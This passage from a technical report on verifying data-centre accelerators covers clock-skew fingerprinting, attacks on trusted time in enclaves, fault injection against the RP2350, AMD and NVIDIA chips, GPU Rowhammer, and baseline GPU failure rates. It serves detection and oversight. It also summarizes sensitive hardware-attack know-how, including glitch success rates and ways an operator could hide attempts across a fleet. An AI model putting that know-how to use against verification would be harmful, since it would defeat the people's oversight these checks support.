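A clock's offset is how wrong it is, and its skew is how fast the offset changes. Drift often means the same as skew, but *BMAR* (2025), a paper on synchronizing recordings from separate devices, uses it for a change in skew. A skew of one part per million (ppm) changes the offset by 86.4 milliseconds a day.

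### Sixty-nine identical computers

In *Remote Physical Device Fingerprinting* (2005), Kohno, Broido and Claffy measured the clock skew of computers over the internet without their owners' help. Many computers put a timestamp in the packets they send, so each packet gives a reading of the sender's clock. Network delays make these readings noisy, but they can only make a packet late, so the researchers plotted the offsets and fitted a line that stayed above all the points and as close to them as possible. They took the slope of that line as the skew.

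Their main test used 69 PCs of the same model, with the same version of Windows, in a university computer room. For 38 days, another computer connected to each PC at random intervals of up to five minutes. The skews ranged from −5.94 to 49.28 ppm, so the fastest clock gained about 4.8 seconds a day on the slowest. Each PC's skew varied much less from day to day, and its highest and lowest daily estimates differed by 0.71 ppm on average. Some PCs still had skews too similar to tell apart.

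The measurements also worked from far away. A laptop's skew varied by only 0.67 ppm when it connected from homes, offices and public networks on both coasts of North America.

Kohno and colleagues estimated from a two-hour recording of internet traffic that skew provides about six bits of information, enough to sort computers into 64 equally common groups. If accelerators varied as much, each group in a cluster of 10,000 would contain about 156. Skew therefore can't pick out one chip from a large cluster, but it can test a claim about a particular chip, since a random replacement would fall into the right group only about one time in 64. The researchers expected the method to be most useful for showing that a device was *not* involved in an event.

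Polcak, Jirasek and Matousek (2014), in *Comment on "Remote Physical Device Fingerprinting"*, confirmed with their own software that the method could identify computers. *On Reliability of Clock-skew-based Remote Computer Identification*, however, warns that precise identification can be hard or even impossible.

Kohno and colleagues also tested the method on a program that imitated 200 computers on one server. All 200 had a skew of about zero, which would not happen with real computers. The researchers told the program's author, and the next version gave each imitation a random skew. An attacker who forges an accelerator's clock readings could also use a random skew, or copy the skew of the real device.

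### A busy processor warms its clock

Murdoch (2006), in *Hot or Not*, used skew to find out what a computer was doing. He targeted Tor, a network that hides the location of the servers on it. He reasoned that an attacker could put a hidden server under heavy load, which would warm its clock crystal and change its skew. The attacker could then measure the skew of every suspected computer and look for the one whose skew changed when the load did.

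Murdoch built a private Tor network. For two hours, one computer repeatedly downloaded a 10-megabyte file from the hidden server, with up to ten requests at once. The downloads then stopped for two hours before the cycle began again. Throughout, another computer requested timestamps directly from the server every one to two seconds.

The work warmed the server by only 1 to 1.5 °C. In the two runs that Murdoch plotted, on different PCs, the estimated skew varied by about 0.3 ppm, and the pattern of work and rest was clearly visible. A shift of 0.3 ppm moves the clock by about 2 milliseconds over two hours. In a test on a third PC, the processor's temperature changed by 5 °C and the estimates varied by about 3 ppm.

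A busy processor can also delay packets, so the effect might have come from software rather than heat. Murdoch ruled this out by warming a PC from outside, two hours on and two hours off, and finding a similar pattern. However, a verifier using the effect has to calibrate each device, because one PC's clock in the main test ran faster when it warmed, the opposite of what Murdoch expected.

In *Hot or Not*, a post on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper, Murdoch explains that he discovered the effect by accident when he noticed a peak in the skew at about the time a hard disk started up. In *An Improved Clock-skew Measurement Technique for Revealing Hidden Services*, Zander and Murdoch (2008) later worked on reducing the two main sources of noise, variable network delays and timestamp rounding.

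One defence Murdoch suggested was to run the processor at full load all the time. A long AI training run comes close to this, so its accelerators might change temperature too little to provide a useful signal, though they should still cool when the run stops.

### How temperature changes a crystal

Many devices keep the date and time with a small crystal that vibrates about 32,000 times a second. It runs fastest near 25 °C and slows down on either side:

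$$s(T) \approx -k\,(T - 25)^2$$

where $T$ is in degrees Celsius and $k$ is typically about 0.034 ppm per degree squared. At 45 °C, the crystal is 20 degrees away from its best temperature and runs 13.6 ppm slow, which is about 1.2 seconds a day. *BMAR* gives a coefficient of 0.036, which would make it 14.4 ppm. It prints the formula without the square, probably by mistake, but the difference between the two coefficients is too small to matter here.

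The effect of one more degree depends on the starting temperature. Going from 25 to 26 °C changes the skew by only 0.034 ppm, but going from 45 to 46 °C changes it by 1.4 ppm.

An accelerator's counter probably doesn't follow this curve. Murdoch explains that the faster crystals common in PCs have a different cut and follow a cubic curve, which can rise with temperature over one range and fall over another. Processors that run at more than a billion cycles a second usually multiply the signal from one of these faster crystals. Nasrullah and Anwar (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of clock security, list temperature-compensated crystals as the usual time source in data centres, but an accelerator's board may use a different kind. A compensated crystal would respond less to heat, and an oven-controlled one, which a small heater keeps at a constant temperature, would respond even less.

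The counter might also run on a signal from the server's motherboard. Moving a GPU to another server would then change the counter's skew, while replacing the GPU might not. Before relying on the skew, a verifier should therefore ask the manufacturer which oscillator drives the counter and measure how the skew changes with temperature.

### Four irregularities in a clock record

A verifier who has collected readings for several weeks can look for four kinds of irregularity:

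| Irregularity | Innocent causes | Possible tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Jump: the offset changes suddenly, with the same skew before and after | Time synchronization; a software fault | Somebody wrote a new value to the counter |
| Lost interval: the counter falls behind or starts again from zero | A power failure; sleep mode; a planned restart | Somebody switched the device off to work on it |
| Changed skew: the clock settles at a new speed | A repair; a new power setting; ageing, if the change is gradual | Somebody replaced the board or oscillator, or supplied a different clock signal |
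| Skew that stops following temperature | New fans or coolant; a neighbouring machine's workload | Software is imitating the counter, or the temperature readings are false |

A counter that somebody set back by ten minutes shows the same value as one that stopped for ten minutes, so the verifier needs a reset count to distinguish them.

A changed skew takes longer to detect. Suppose a clock has gained 1.04 seconds a day (12 ppm) for months, then starts gaining 2.59 seconds a day (30 ppm). Ageing could not plausibly cause this overnight, because it typically changes a crystal's frequency by a few ppm a year at most. If a repair caused it, the operator should be able to produce a record. Power settings could also be the cause, since Kohno and colleagues found that a Windows laptop's skew changed when it switched to battery power.

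The fourth irregularity gives the verifier a second way to estimate the GPU's temperature. If an operator reports that a GPU was idle and cool all night, but its clock skew stayed at its usual full-load level, the two records conflict. The comparison needs care in a crowded rack because machines can warm each other. Murdoch cites a case in which one machine warmed its neighbour by 3 °C. Temperature also complicates the work of radio engineers who identify transmitters by small manufacturing defects. *Characterizing and Mitigating the Effects of Device Temperature on RF Fingerprinting Accuracy* (2026) finds that a device's internal temperature strongly affects these fingerprints.

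### How old a signed report can be

A verifier can find the maximum age of a report using only its own clock. Suppose it sends a nonce at 12:00:00 and receives the signed report at 12:00:02. The signature is then at most two seconds old. Delay-based location checks use the same round-trip time to find the maximum distance to the device.

The measurements in the report may be much older than the signature. A signed counter could show how old they are if the device recorded the counter's value $C_m$ when it took the measurements and included it in the report with the current value $C_n$. Their age would then be $(C_n - C_m)/f$. Even with a skew of 50 ppm, the error after a week would be only about 30 seconds, as long as the counter kept running and nobody rewrote it.

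Measuring the skew itself is harder if the host is hostile. The host can hold back the request before the device sees it, or the answer after the device signs it. The verifier knows only that the device read its counter at some point during the round trip. If the verifier accepts answers within $D$ seconds and compares readings taken $T$ seconds apart, then

$$\text{error in the skew} \leq \frac{D}{T}.$$

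With a one-second limit, the error could be as large as 11.6 ppm after a day but only 0.39 ppm after 30 days. An operator who had replaced the oscillator with one 10 ppm faster or slower could hide the difference for only about 28 hours by gradually changing the delay. After that, the operator would have to miss the deadline, reveal the new skew or restart the counter, and daily restarts would be suspicious too.

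A shift caused by temperature may last only a few hours, so detecting it requires a much shorter time limit for answers. To be sure of detecting a shift like the one in Murdoch's main experiment, the verifier would need answers within about 2 milliseconds, which is probably impractical. A 13.6 ppm shift would be easier to detect because it would move the clock by 98 milliseconds in two hours.

### Trusted time in secure enclaves

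SGX researchers have studied a similar problem, in which a protected program needs the time but runs on a machine whose owner may want to give it the wrong time. Intel provided a trusted time function for enclaves but deprecated it in 2020. Current designs often use the CPU's time-stamp counter, which increases at a fixed rate.

In the first version of SGX, an enclave has to get the counter's value from the operating system. Newer versions let the enclave read it directly, but the host can change the counter whenever it interrupts the enclave. If the enclave runs in a virtual machine, the software that manages the machine can also add an offset to the counter or multiply its rate. Nasrullah and Anwar call an attack time travel when it makes the clock jump, and time warping when it makes the clock run at the wrong speed. They also describe a third kind, which makes the clock less precise,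 and a physical form of time warping, in which an attacker heats the crystal with a laser and leaves no digital trace.

*Triad* (Fernandez, Brito and Fetzer, 2023) proposes that a group of enclaves keep time together. *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and Simonet-Boulogne, 2025) shows that a hostile host can defeat this design by delaying messages. Triad's original code isn't public, so Bettinger and colleagues wrote their own version and had to fill in some details of how an enclave calibrates its clock.

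In their version, the enclave sends a remote time server some messages to answer immediately and others to answer after one second. It compares how far the counter advances in each case to calculate how many counts make a second. The correct figure was 2,900 million. When the host delayed the one-second answers by 100 milliseconds, the enclave calculated about 3,191 million, and its clock lost 91 milliseconds every second. Delaying the immediate answers instead made the clock gain 113 milliseconds a second. The host could cause these errors even though it couldn't read or change the encrypted messages. The fast clock's time then spread to uncompromised machines, because Triad's enclaves adopt a neighbour's time if it is later than their own.

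These errors are around 100,000 ppm, thousands of times larger than the natural differences between crystals. A verifier with its own clock would detect them within seconds, but an enclave that relies on the host for its messages may not.

Later in 2025, *TriHaRd*, by Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, repaired the design by calibrating each clock over a longer period and having the enclaves check one another's clocks without copying them. In the tests, an enclave could go at most about two seconds without a new check. The researchers attacked one of three enclaves by making its clock run slow and then jump to the correct time before each check. The error stayed within 130 microseconds, so the attacker gained very little. The attack also caused an obvious loss of service, cutting the clock's availability from more than 99.9% to 60%.

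This is encouraging, but the design assumes that the attacker controls fewer than half of the machines, so a regulator would again have to run some of them itself. The design also needs honest neighbours because the host can delay answers to make a slow clock appear correct when it matches an earlier time.

*Pearl* (Robotin, Decouchant and colleagues, 2026), a study of fair ordering in blockchains, assumes that enclaves have no trusted clock. The host supplies each timestamp, and the enclave checks only that it is later than the previous one. The host also decides when the enclave sees a transaction. The paper proves that this lets hosts corrupt two standard kinds of fair ordering when nearly half of the machines are dishonest and message delays have no dependable limit. Both kinds become possible when the maximum delay is known, which is another argument for strict deadlines.

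Confidential virtual machines have better protection. Intel's version detects attempts by the host to shift a virtual machine's counter, and AMD's SecureTSC feature keeps each machine's counter increasing steadily. But both protect a clock on the CPU, not one on the accelerator. A TPM could be used instead, but Bettinger and colleagues note that its owner can make its clock run up to 32.5% fast or slow.

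### Why the counter has to be signed

The host's ordinary clock is of little use to the verifier because time synchronization keeps correcting it against a network reference, which removes the long-term skew the verifier wants to measure. Murdoch found that synchronization reacts too slowly to hide changes over a few hours, but the operator still controls the clock.

The method therefore needs a counter on the accelerator that runs without corrections, and a signature on each reading. Without signatures, the operator could use the device's known skew to calculate a convincing series of readings. Even with signatures, firmware could falsify the counter. On the RISC-V processors that *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) describes, enclaves can read a counter of the time since the last restart, but any firmware with the highest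 privileges can overwrite it. A counter that no firmware can write to would be much better.

It isn't clear whether any current accelerator offers a signed, free-running counter. NVIDIA's GPU claims include no clock, though the raw report might, and other manufacturers' reports may differ. A regulator should ask for such a counter when it negotiates what a report must contain, since most processors already count time internally and signing one more number would take little extra work.

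An accelerator could also sign readings from two counters that run on different oscillators. Murdoch suggested a similar comparison between a PC's system clock and its sound card, which has its own crystal. If the chip read both counters at the same moment, the host couldn't change their ratio by delaying messages. If the two oscillators responded differently to heat, the ratio would shift when the chip warmed up. The verifier could detect small shifts without a 2-millisecond deadline.

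Neither design would stop somebody who had the device key. An attacker with access to the board could also replace an oscillator with one tuned to the old skew. *CPU-Auth* (2026), which identifies devices by their physical properties, describes such fingerprints as inherently less secure than dedicated security hardware. An unchanged skew is weak evidence that nobody has touched the board, though a change is a good reason to ask for a repair record or inspect the board.

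## The RP2350 challenge and the crashes left by fault injection

Unlike swapping an oscillator, which permanently changes a chip's clock, fault injection disturbs the chip's voltage, clock or surroundings too briefly to affect the clock skew. It may also leave the stored firmware unchanged. But most attempts fail, and a failed attempt often crashes the chip, so a long series of unexplained restarts may be the clearest sign of the attack.

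### Why most attempts fail

The attacker has to get both the strength and the timing of the fault right. In *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, Buhren and Krachenfels (2021) briefly lowered the supply voltage of AMD's secure processor. AMD's genuine firmware nearly always started as usual after a shallow dip and nearly always failed after a deep one. The faults useful to the attacker came from a narrow range in between, where the result was unpredictable.

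The mistake also has to affect the right instruction. If the chip skips the instruction that rejects a bad signature, it continues as if the signature were valid. If it skips a different one, it may get an unimportant calculation wrong, reject the firmware anyway or crash. *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues, 2021) explains that after a failed attempt the target may behave erratically, crash or hang, and the attacker has to reset it before trying again.

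Some chips contain sensors that detect these disturbances. A brownout detector resets the chip when the supply voltage falls too low for reliable operation, which also happens during ordinary power problems. A glitch detector stops the chip when it detects a much shorter disturbance. The designer has to choose its sensitivity, because a very sensitive detector will also stop healthy chips whose power supply is a little noisy.

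### A prize for breaking a chip

How well glitch detectors work is hard to judge because manufacturers rarely invite outsiders to defeat them. Raspberry Pi, the British company known for its small, cheap computers, did so in August 2024, just after releasing the RP2350, a microcontroller (a small single-chip computer for controlling devices). Tom's Hardware's *It looks like the Raspberry Pi RP2350 Hacking Challenge has been beaten* lists the chip's four main security features as secure boot, a separation between trusted and untrusted software, glitch detectors, and a coprocessor that double-checks important steps. IOActive's *Characterizing the Raspberry Pico 2 FI Countermeasures* reports that two security firms had tested the secure boot and the glitch detectors for months before the release.

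Raspberry Pi's *Can you hack our new chip?* offered $10,000 to the first person to read a 128-bit secret from a locked chip within 30 days. Anyone could enter and use hardware or software attacks. The secret was in one-time-programmable memory, which also holds the chip's security settings. Nobody had reported a break by 5 September, so Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge* (2024) doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year.

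In January 2025, Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* announced four winning entries. Raspberry Pi paid the full $20,000 for each. It had also commissioned Hextree, a security company that helped run the challenge, to evaluate the defences, and Hextree found a fifth attack. All five attacks required physical access to the chip.

Aedan Cullen interrupted the power to the RP2350's one-time-programmable memory during start-up. To detect such faults, the chip reads a known test value alongside its security settings, and a power fault should have corrupted that value. Instead, the memory kept returning the test value after it lost power. The chip accepted the test value as its security settings, and it happened to be one that allowed debugging.

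Marius Muench used a voltage glitch to make the chip skip an instruction while it was handling a reboot command. The chip then started his unsigned code without checking a signature. The software that received the command was protected against faults, but it passed the command to an unprotected function.

Kévin Courdesses fired a laser at the back of the RP2350's exposed silicon just before the signature check. This made the chip check genuine firmware and then run different firmware. Hextree used electromagnetic pulses to cause two faults in a row, which stopped the chip from locking part of its memory.

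IOActive's team opened the chip and photographed the memory with a focused ion beam, but they could only recover the combined value of each pair of neighbouring bits. They didn't inject any faults, so an attack of this kind would never cause a suspicious restart.

### What the glitch detectors missed

Hextree found that the detectors, at their highest sensitivity, caught many voltage glitches but missed enough for an attack to be feasible with some effort. When a detector catches a glitch, it halts the chip, and the attacker has to restart it. Even when the detectors don't prevent an attack, they slow it down and increase the number of restarts.

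The conference slides *Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) explain two of the misses. Raspberry Pi had calibrated the detectors for the chip's normal clock speed, but the part of the start-up code that Muench attacked runs on a slower clock. The detectors also measure the voltage only at certain places on the chip, so they can miss an electromagnetic pulse that disturbs a small area elsewhere, and laser light is even more localized.

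Raspberry Pi concluded that it had overestimated the detectors, the difficulty of causing several faults in one attack, and the cost of laser equipment. It released a revised chip, A4, in July 2025. Elektor's *RP2350 A4 Stepping* reports that A4 fixed three flaws in the start-up code that the challenge uncovered. Muench and colleagues list fixes for all four fault attacks but none for the ion-beam attack. To counter that attack, Raspberry Pi suggested storing each bit of a secret next to its opposite, so that every combined pair looks the same.

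A second challenge invited people to infer a key from the chip's power draw and similar signals. According to *Side-Channel Analysis of the RP2350 Challenge 2* (2026), the organizers had received no winning entry by 2 September 2026.

A laser attack soon defeated the revised chip, the A4. In *Shoot on (Core)Sight*, Plin (2026) attacked one with its glitch detectors at maximum sensitivity and debugging permanently disabled in its memory. A separate register can override the debug setting while the chip runs. Laser pulses at two points on the silicon changed this register and opened the debug port, and Plin could then read a 128-bit test secret.

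The stored setting still showed debugging as disabled, so a report based on it would have looked normal. The same could happen on a chip with Caliptra.

The attack also involved very few restarts. Plin reset the chip once, into a rescue mode that runs none of the owner's firmware, and then fired laser pulses until the port opened. Once the laser was calibrated, this took as little as five seconds. But the equipment cost about $250,000, and reaching the back of the silicon required damaging the package. Plin also calibrated the laser on the same chip before locking it, so the experiment doesn't show how many attempts an attacker would need on an already locked chip.

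### Attempts per success on larger processors

A server processor is a better guide to accelerators than a microcontroller is. Buhren and Krachenfels's 2021 attack on the secure processor in three generations of AMD's EPYC CPUs gave researchers the key at the top of AMD's chain of versioned keys. The parts cost about $42, which supports Ansari's view that groups without a state's resources can carry out fault injection.

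Their rig made just over 1,100 attempts an hour and reset the whole CPU after each failure. The researchers reported results for all attempts, including the search for good settings, and for the best settings alone. The figures in the table are attempts divided by successes. The table also includes Bittner and colleagues' attack on the Tegra X2, an NVIDIA processor for cars and robots that combines CPU cores with a small GPU. The hobbyist figure comes from mkesenheimer's *Glitching the Raspberry Pico with a Raspberry Pico* and may not apply to an RP2350 with its detectors at full sensitivity.

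| Target | Attempts per success | Time per success | Failed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD Milan | About 2,860 overall; 780 with the best settings | 46.5 minutes on average | All ended in a reset |
| AMD Rome | About 910 overall; 580 with the best settings | Not reported separately | All ended in a reset |
| AMD Naples | About 770 overall; 510 with the best settings | 13.5 minutes on average | All ended in a reset |
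| NVIDIA Tegra X2 | Not reported | First two after about 8 hours; later usually under 2 seconds | Crashes, hangs and erratic behaviour; shares not reported |
| RP2350, hobbyist's voltage glitch | About 40 | Not reported | Not reported |
| RP2350 A4, Plin's laser | Not reported | As little as 5 seconds after calibration | Not reported; one reset at the start |

On the AMD chips, at least 99.8% of attempts ended in a reset even with the best settings. The number of crashes among these is unknown, because in every failure the secure processor stopped reading from the flash memory, which it does both when it correctly rejects a false key and when it crashes. A verifier that counts restarts doesn't need to distinguish the two.

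The reported waiting times don't quite match the counts. At 1,100 attempts an hour or slightly more, the best settings should have produced a success about every 27 minutes on Naples and 41 minutes on Milan. Buhren and Krachenfels note that successes were not spread evenly over time, which may explain part of the difference. The Milan experiments alone took 486,695 attempts, or nearly 18 days of continuous resets.

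The Tegra X2 results show how much practice helps an attacker. Bittner and colleagues wanted to activate a hidden start-up program that NVIDIA uses to examine faulty chips and disables with fuses in products on sale. Their first successes took about eight hours. Once they knew what worked, they could do it within ten seconds, and an attacker could repeat the attack at every start without a noticeable delay. Counting restarts would be little use against such a well-practised attacker.

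NVIDIA reproduced the attack and told the researchers that all its newer Tegra chips have countermeasures. It has also patented a glitch detector in which circuits on one power supply monitor the voltage of another. Both groups of researchers consider this promising but warn that some glitches could still get past it. None of these experiments used a data-centre accelerator, so the rates on an H100 might be very different.

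### Five thousand restarts

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the attacker needs $1/p$ attempts on average, and the probability of success within $n$ attempts is

$$P(\text{success within } n) = 1 - (1-p)^n.$$

At a success rate of one in 5,000 attempts, an attacker who restarts the chip for each attempt would need an average of 5,000 restarts to succeed. Half of all attackers would succeed within about 3,470 attempts and one in a hundred within 50, but one in twenty would need more than about 15,000.

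Suppose a verifier inspects any accelerator with more than ten unexplained restarts. An attacker who stopped at ten would have a 0.2% chance of success if one attempt in 5,000 works, a 1.3% chance at the best rate on Milan, and a 22% chance at the hobbyist's rate of one in 40. The limit would probably be useless against an attack as reliable as the one on the Tegra X2.

If the limit is ten a week, an attacker who stayed below it would need almost ten years to make 5,000 attempts. An operator with many accelerators could finish sooner by making five attempts on each of 1,000 chips, and no chip would have more than five unexplained restarts. The operator would have a 63% chance of breaking at least one chip, which might be enough if the aim was to copy a key or study start-up code that all the chips share. The verifier should therefore add up restarts across the fleet as well as for each chip.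 The operator would also have to fit attack equipment to 1,000 boards, which an inspector would probably notice.

### Who counts the restarts

These calculations assume that somebody records every restart. In the AMD attack, a counter kept by the updatable firmware, the obvious place for one, would have recorded almost none. The attack targets the secure processor's read-only boot code, which runs before that firmware. A failed attempt ends before the firmware can start and update the count, and a successful one starts the attacker's firmware instead.

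The server's TPM probably wouldn't count the failed attempts. Its reset count normally goes up when the server's start-up firmware sends it a command, and these attempts fail before that happens. The server's management controller might log the resets, but the operator controls that log.

A better counter would be part of the chip's reset circuit and would count each start before any code runs. The chip could also count completed starts, and the difference between the two counts would be the number of failed starts. If an accelerator reported 5,212 starts and 209 completed ones, the 5,003 failed starts would need an explanation.

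Storing the first count is difficult. Fuses would keep it through a power cut, but each start would use one up. An ordinary register would be cheap, but the attacker could clear it by switching off the power. The count needs rewritable non-volatile memory inside the chip, and the chip must finish updating it before it starts checking the firmware. An attacker might then try to block the update with another fault. Needing a second fault would make each attempt harder, but Raspberry Pi's experience suggests that causing two faults in a row is easier than designers expect.

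A successful attacker could also falsify the count. Buhren and Krachenfels point out that a confidential VM's attestation still passes when the host runs their modified SEV firmware. The evidence has to come from an earlier report, sent while the attempts were still failing, or from a device the attack doesn't affect. An electricity meter outside the server, for example, would show that the machine ran below its normal load for 40 minutes.

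Plin also considers a defence in which firmware monitors the debug register and restarts the chip if the register changes unexpectedly. This has the same weakness as a firmware counter, because the attacker can stop the processor before the firmware detects the change, or start the chip in rescue mode so that the firmware never runs.

### Attacks on a laboratory bench

Often the restarts happen on a machine the verifier doesn't monitor. An attacker can buy an EPYC CPU and reset it half a million times in a laboratory without sending anybody a report. Buhren and Krachenfels describe how the attacker could then use a key copied from that CPU to fake attestation reports and take over a virtual machine on an untouched server. That server would have no unusual restarts, so the verifier could detect the fake only by checking the report against its list of the cluster's chips.

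If the attacker needs a particular chip from the cluster, the chip's absence is a better signal than its restarts. The researchers took less than four hours to prepare a Milan server, and then 46.5 minutes on average to succeed. The whole attack could take less than five hours, so a verifier that assumed it takes at least eight would have allowed too long an absence. Hourly reports with a two-hour grace period would still reveal the absence.

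The attack is harder to notice if the attacker leaves the equipment in place. The microcontroller that Buhren and Krachenfels used is small enough to fit inside a normal server. It could reset the machine automatically until an attempt succeeded. The server would then start the modified firmware, and would appear to have booted unusually slowly. A slow boot is weak evidence by itself, because failing memory and firmware updates can also cause one. But if the same server takes 40 minutes to boot every time, it is worth inspecting in person.

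An inspector who opened the server would have a good chance of finding the equipment. The AMD attack needed two wires soldered to the motherboard. For the Tegra X2, Bittner and colleagues removed components and soldered on a transistor. In the *USENIX WOOT'25 Artifact Appendix* (2025), Muench and colleagues say that two of their five attacks need specially prepared chips, and that the preparation is irreversible and may destroy them. NVIDIA suggested that manufacturers cover sensitive parts of the board with tough epoxy or metal shields. These would slow an attacker, and an inspector could easily see damage to them.

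### Memory errors instead of resets

An attacker can also cause faults in a GPU's memory using ordinary software. Memory chips store bits as electric charges arranged in rows. If a program repeatedly activates one row fast enough, charge can leak from the rows beside it and change some of their bits. Researchers have known about this effect, called Rowhammer, on CPUs for more than a decade. *GPUHammer* (2025) demonstrated it on NVIDIA's A6000, a workstation GPU that cloud companies also rent out. The changed bits made machine-learning models less accurate.

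*GPUThor* (2026) describes several successors to *GPUHammer* in which a program on the GPU could take control of the whole system. *GPUThor* itself caused up to 23,500 times as many bit flips as earlier GPU attacks. All these attacks targeted GDDR memory. Hopper GPUs such as the H100 use high-bandwidth memory, which might be more or less vulnerable.

An attacker can use Rowhammer without restarting the GPU or opening the server, and the attack leaves the measured firmware unchanged. Its traces are memory errors. The main defence NVIDIA recommends is error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra check bits with each block of data. A typical code repairs one wrong bit in a block and detects two. If three or more are wrong, it may miss the error or change the wrong bit. The GPU can count the errors it repairs or detects.

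*GPUThor* concludes that ECC is not a secure defence on GPUs. ECC may still provide evidence of the attack, for the same reason that voltage glitching causes crashes. If each bit in a 72-bit block changed independently with probability 0.001, then for every block with three wrong bits there would be about 43 with two and 1,200 with one. The attacker would cause more than a thousand recorded errors to get one that the code might miss. Real bit changes aren't independent, because some memory cells are much weaker than others. An attacker who knew where the weak cells were could cause far fewer unwanted errors.

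An operator attacking its own GPU could more easily keep the evidence from the verifier by switching ECC off, so that the GPU neither corrects nor counts errors, or by editing the error counts if they reach the verifier through the host. A verifier should therefore ask for the ECC setting and the error counts in the signed report.

Worn or defective memory also causes errors, often in the same few rows. Moving the suspicious program to another GPU can help distinguish the causes. If the first GPU keeps producing errors whatever it runs, its memory is probably faulty. If errors start on the second GPU when the program is moved there and stop when it is removed, somebody should examine the program.

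## How often healthy GPUs fail: Meta's Llama 3 training run

GPUs crash, build up memory errors and lose contact with their servers even when nobody has attacked them. A verifier needs to know how often this happens in an ordinary cluster before treating a restart or a loss of contact as suspicious. The best-known figures come from Meta, which in 2024 described how it trained Llama 3 405B, a large language model, on up to 16,384 H100s.

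The GPUs in such a run exchange results after every step, so a single failure can force the whole job to restart from its last saved state. Meta therefore had good reason to record the cause of each failure.

### 419 interruptions in 54 days

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions over 54 days. Meta had planned 47 of them, for firmware upgrades, configuration changes and similar work. The other 419 were unexpected:

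| Cause | Interruptions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 | 35% |
| GPU's high-bandwidth memory | 72 | 17% |
| Software bug | 54 | 13% |
| Network switch or cable | 35 | 8% |
| Unplanned server maintenance | 32 | 8% |
| Other server parts, such as network cards and power supplies | 21 | 5% |
| GPU's on-chip memory | 19 | 5% |
| GPU's system processor | 17 | 4% |
| GPU's heat contact or sensor, or silent calculation errors | 12 | 3% |
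| Communication timeouts and other software | 9 | 2% |

The percentages here are calculated from Meta's interruption counts. Meta published 30.1% for faulty GPUs, which doesn't match its count of 148, so its figure of 58.7% for all GPU causes is also too low. By count, GPUs caused 268 of the interruptions, or 64%.

The run used 16,384 GPUs for 54 days, so the rate was

$$\frac{419}{16{,}384 \times 54} = \frac{419}{884{,}736} \approx 0.00047 \text{ interruptions per GPU-day}.$$

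At this rate, a fleet of 100,000 GPUs would have about 47 unexpected interruptions a day, or about one every half-hour. GPU faults would cause about 30 of them.

Only three interruptions needed significant manual work, and Meta's software handled the rest. A verifier therefore couldn't expect a repair ticket for every restart, because most would have no ticket, only an entry in a log that the operator's own software wrote.

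### An interrupted job is not a reset chip

The figure of 47 a day counts stopped jobs, so the number of GPU resets could be higher or lower. A software bug can stop a job without any GPU needing a reset, and a fault on a spare GPU can require a reset while every job keeps running.

NVIDIA's driver labels GPU faults with numbered XID codes. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report by Lablup, which makes software for managing GPU clusters, groups the codes Lablup observed according to the response they require. If a GPU has "fallen off the bus", meaning that the server can no longer reach it, somebody has to reboot the server. Certain errors on NVLink, the connection between GPUs, require a GPU reset, as does a timeout of the GPU's system processor. After a memory error that the GPU has contained, restarting the program is enough.

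A GPU's reset count also depends partly on faults in other GPUs in the same server. The operators of Delta, an academic supercomputer in Illinois, usually reboot the whole server after a fault, because resetting one GPU also means reloading drivers and other software. On a server with four GPUs, each of these reboots restarts three healthy GPUs along with the faulty one.

### Fleet studies since Llama 3

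*Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025), one of the most detailed studies of GPU faults, compared Delta's 448 A100s over 895 days with its 608 newer H100s over 146 days. The two groups ran at similar temperatures and did similar work. The H100s were part of GH200 "superchips", which attach each GPU closely to a CPU, so separate H100 cards may behave differently.

The table converts the counts in the preprint of *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025) into daily rates for a fleet of 100,000 GPUs. It also includes Lablup's 55-day figures for 504 B200s, which are from NVIDIA's later Blackwell generation. The original counts are in brackets.

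| Event | A100 | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious memory error | 8 (34) | 27 (24) | 7 (2) |
| GPU fell off the bus | 2 (10) | 0 (0) | 7 (2) |
| NVLink error | 479 (1,922) | 0 (0) | 18 (5) |
| GPU replaced | 1 (4) | 2 (2) | Not reported |

Some of these counts are too small to support firm comparisons. At the A100's rate, for example, Delta's H100s would have fallen off the bus about twice in 146 days, with about a one-in-nine chance of no such failures. The B200 memory figure covers only errors that the GPU managed to contain. The drop in NVLink errors is much too large to be chance, so a baseline from the previous generation can be very misleading.

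Reset rates are more consistent for the newer chips. Of the 17 failures that Lablup recorded, six required a GPU reset and two a server reboot, or about 29 a day in a fleet of 100,000. Delta's H100s had 24 uncorrectable memory errors and three system-processor errors, which would also require resets, or about 30 a day. With so few events, the agreement is partly luck, but the rates suggest that a given GPU needs a reset because of its own fault about once in nine years. If all eight GPUs in a server restart together, each would restart because of faults slightly less than once a year. Planned maintenance would add more restarts. The AMD attacks, by comparison, took hundreds of restarts per success.

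*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day for a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. With eight GPUs in each server, that would be 29 a day for 100,000 GPUs, about 40% below the Llama 3 rate. But the paper also estimates a failure every 18 minutes at that scale, or 80 a day, which is inconsistent with the first figure. Lablup cites another estimate of one every 30 minutes, or 48 a day. A verifier should probably treat anything from 30 to 80 a day as ordinary for a training job on 100,000 GPUs.

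The causes had changed too. Faulty GPU processors, once the leading cause, accounted for only 7.4% of interruptions, partly because Meta had begun isolating malfunctioning GPUs more aggressively. Memory faults were now the most common cause, at 22.9%. An operator's maintenance policy can evidently change the normal mix of failures.

Failure rates from different companies are hard to compare because each company defines failure differently. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites 38,236 explicit failures in three months at ByteDance and mentions a fleet of 9,600 GPUs. If all the failures came from that fleet, the rate would be about 90 times Meta's, so ByteDance was probably counting much smaller events or more machines. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites an IBM hardware failure rate of 2–5% a month and says many of the failures needed repair by the vendor. If the percentage refers to servers, that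 is 0.7 to 1.7 failures per 1,000 servers a day, which is plausible next to Meta's 2.3 for all causes.

### How long a faulty GPU is away

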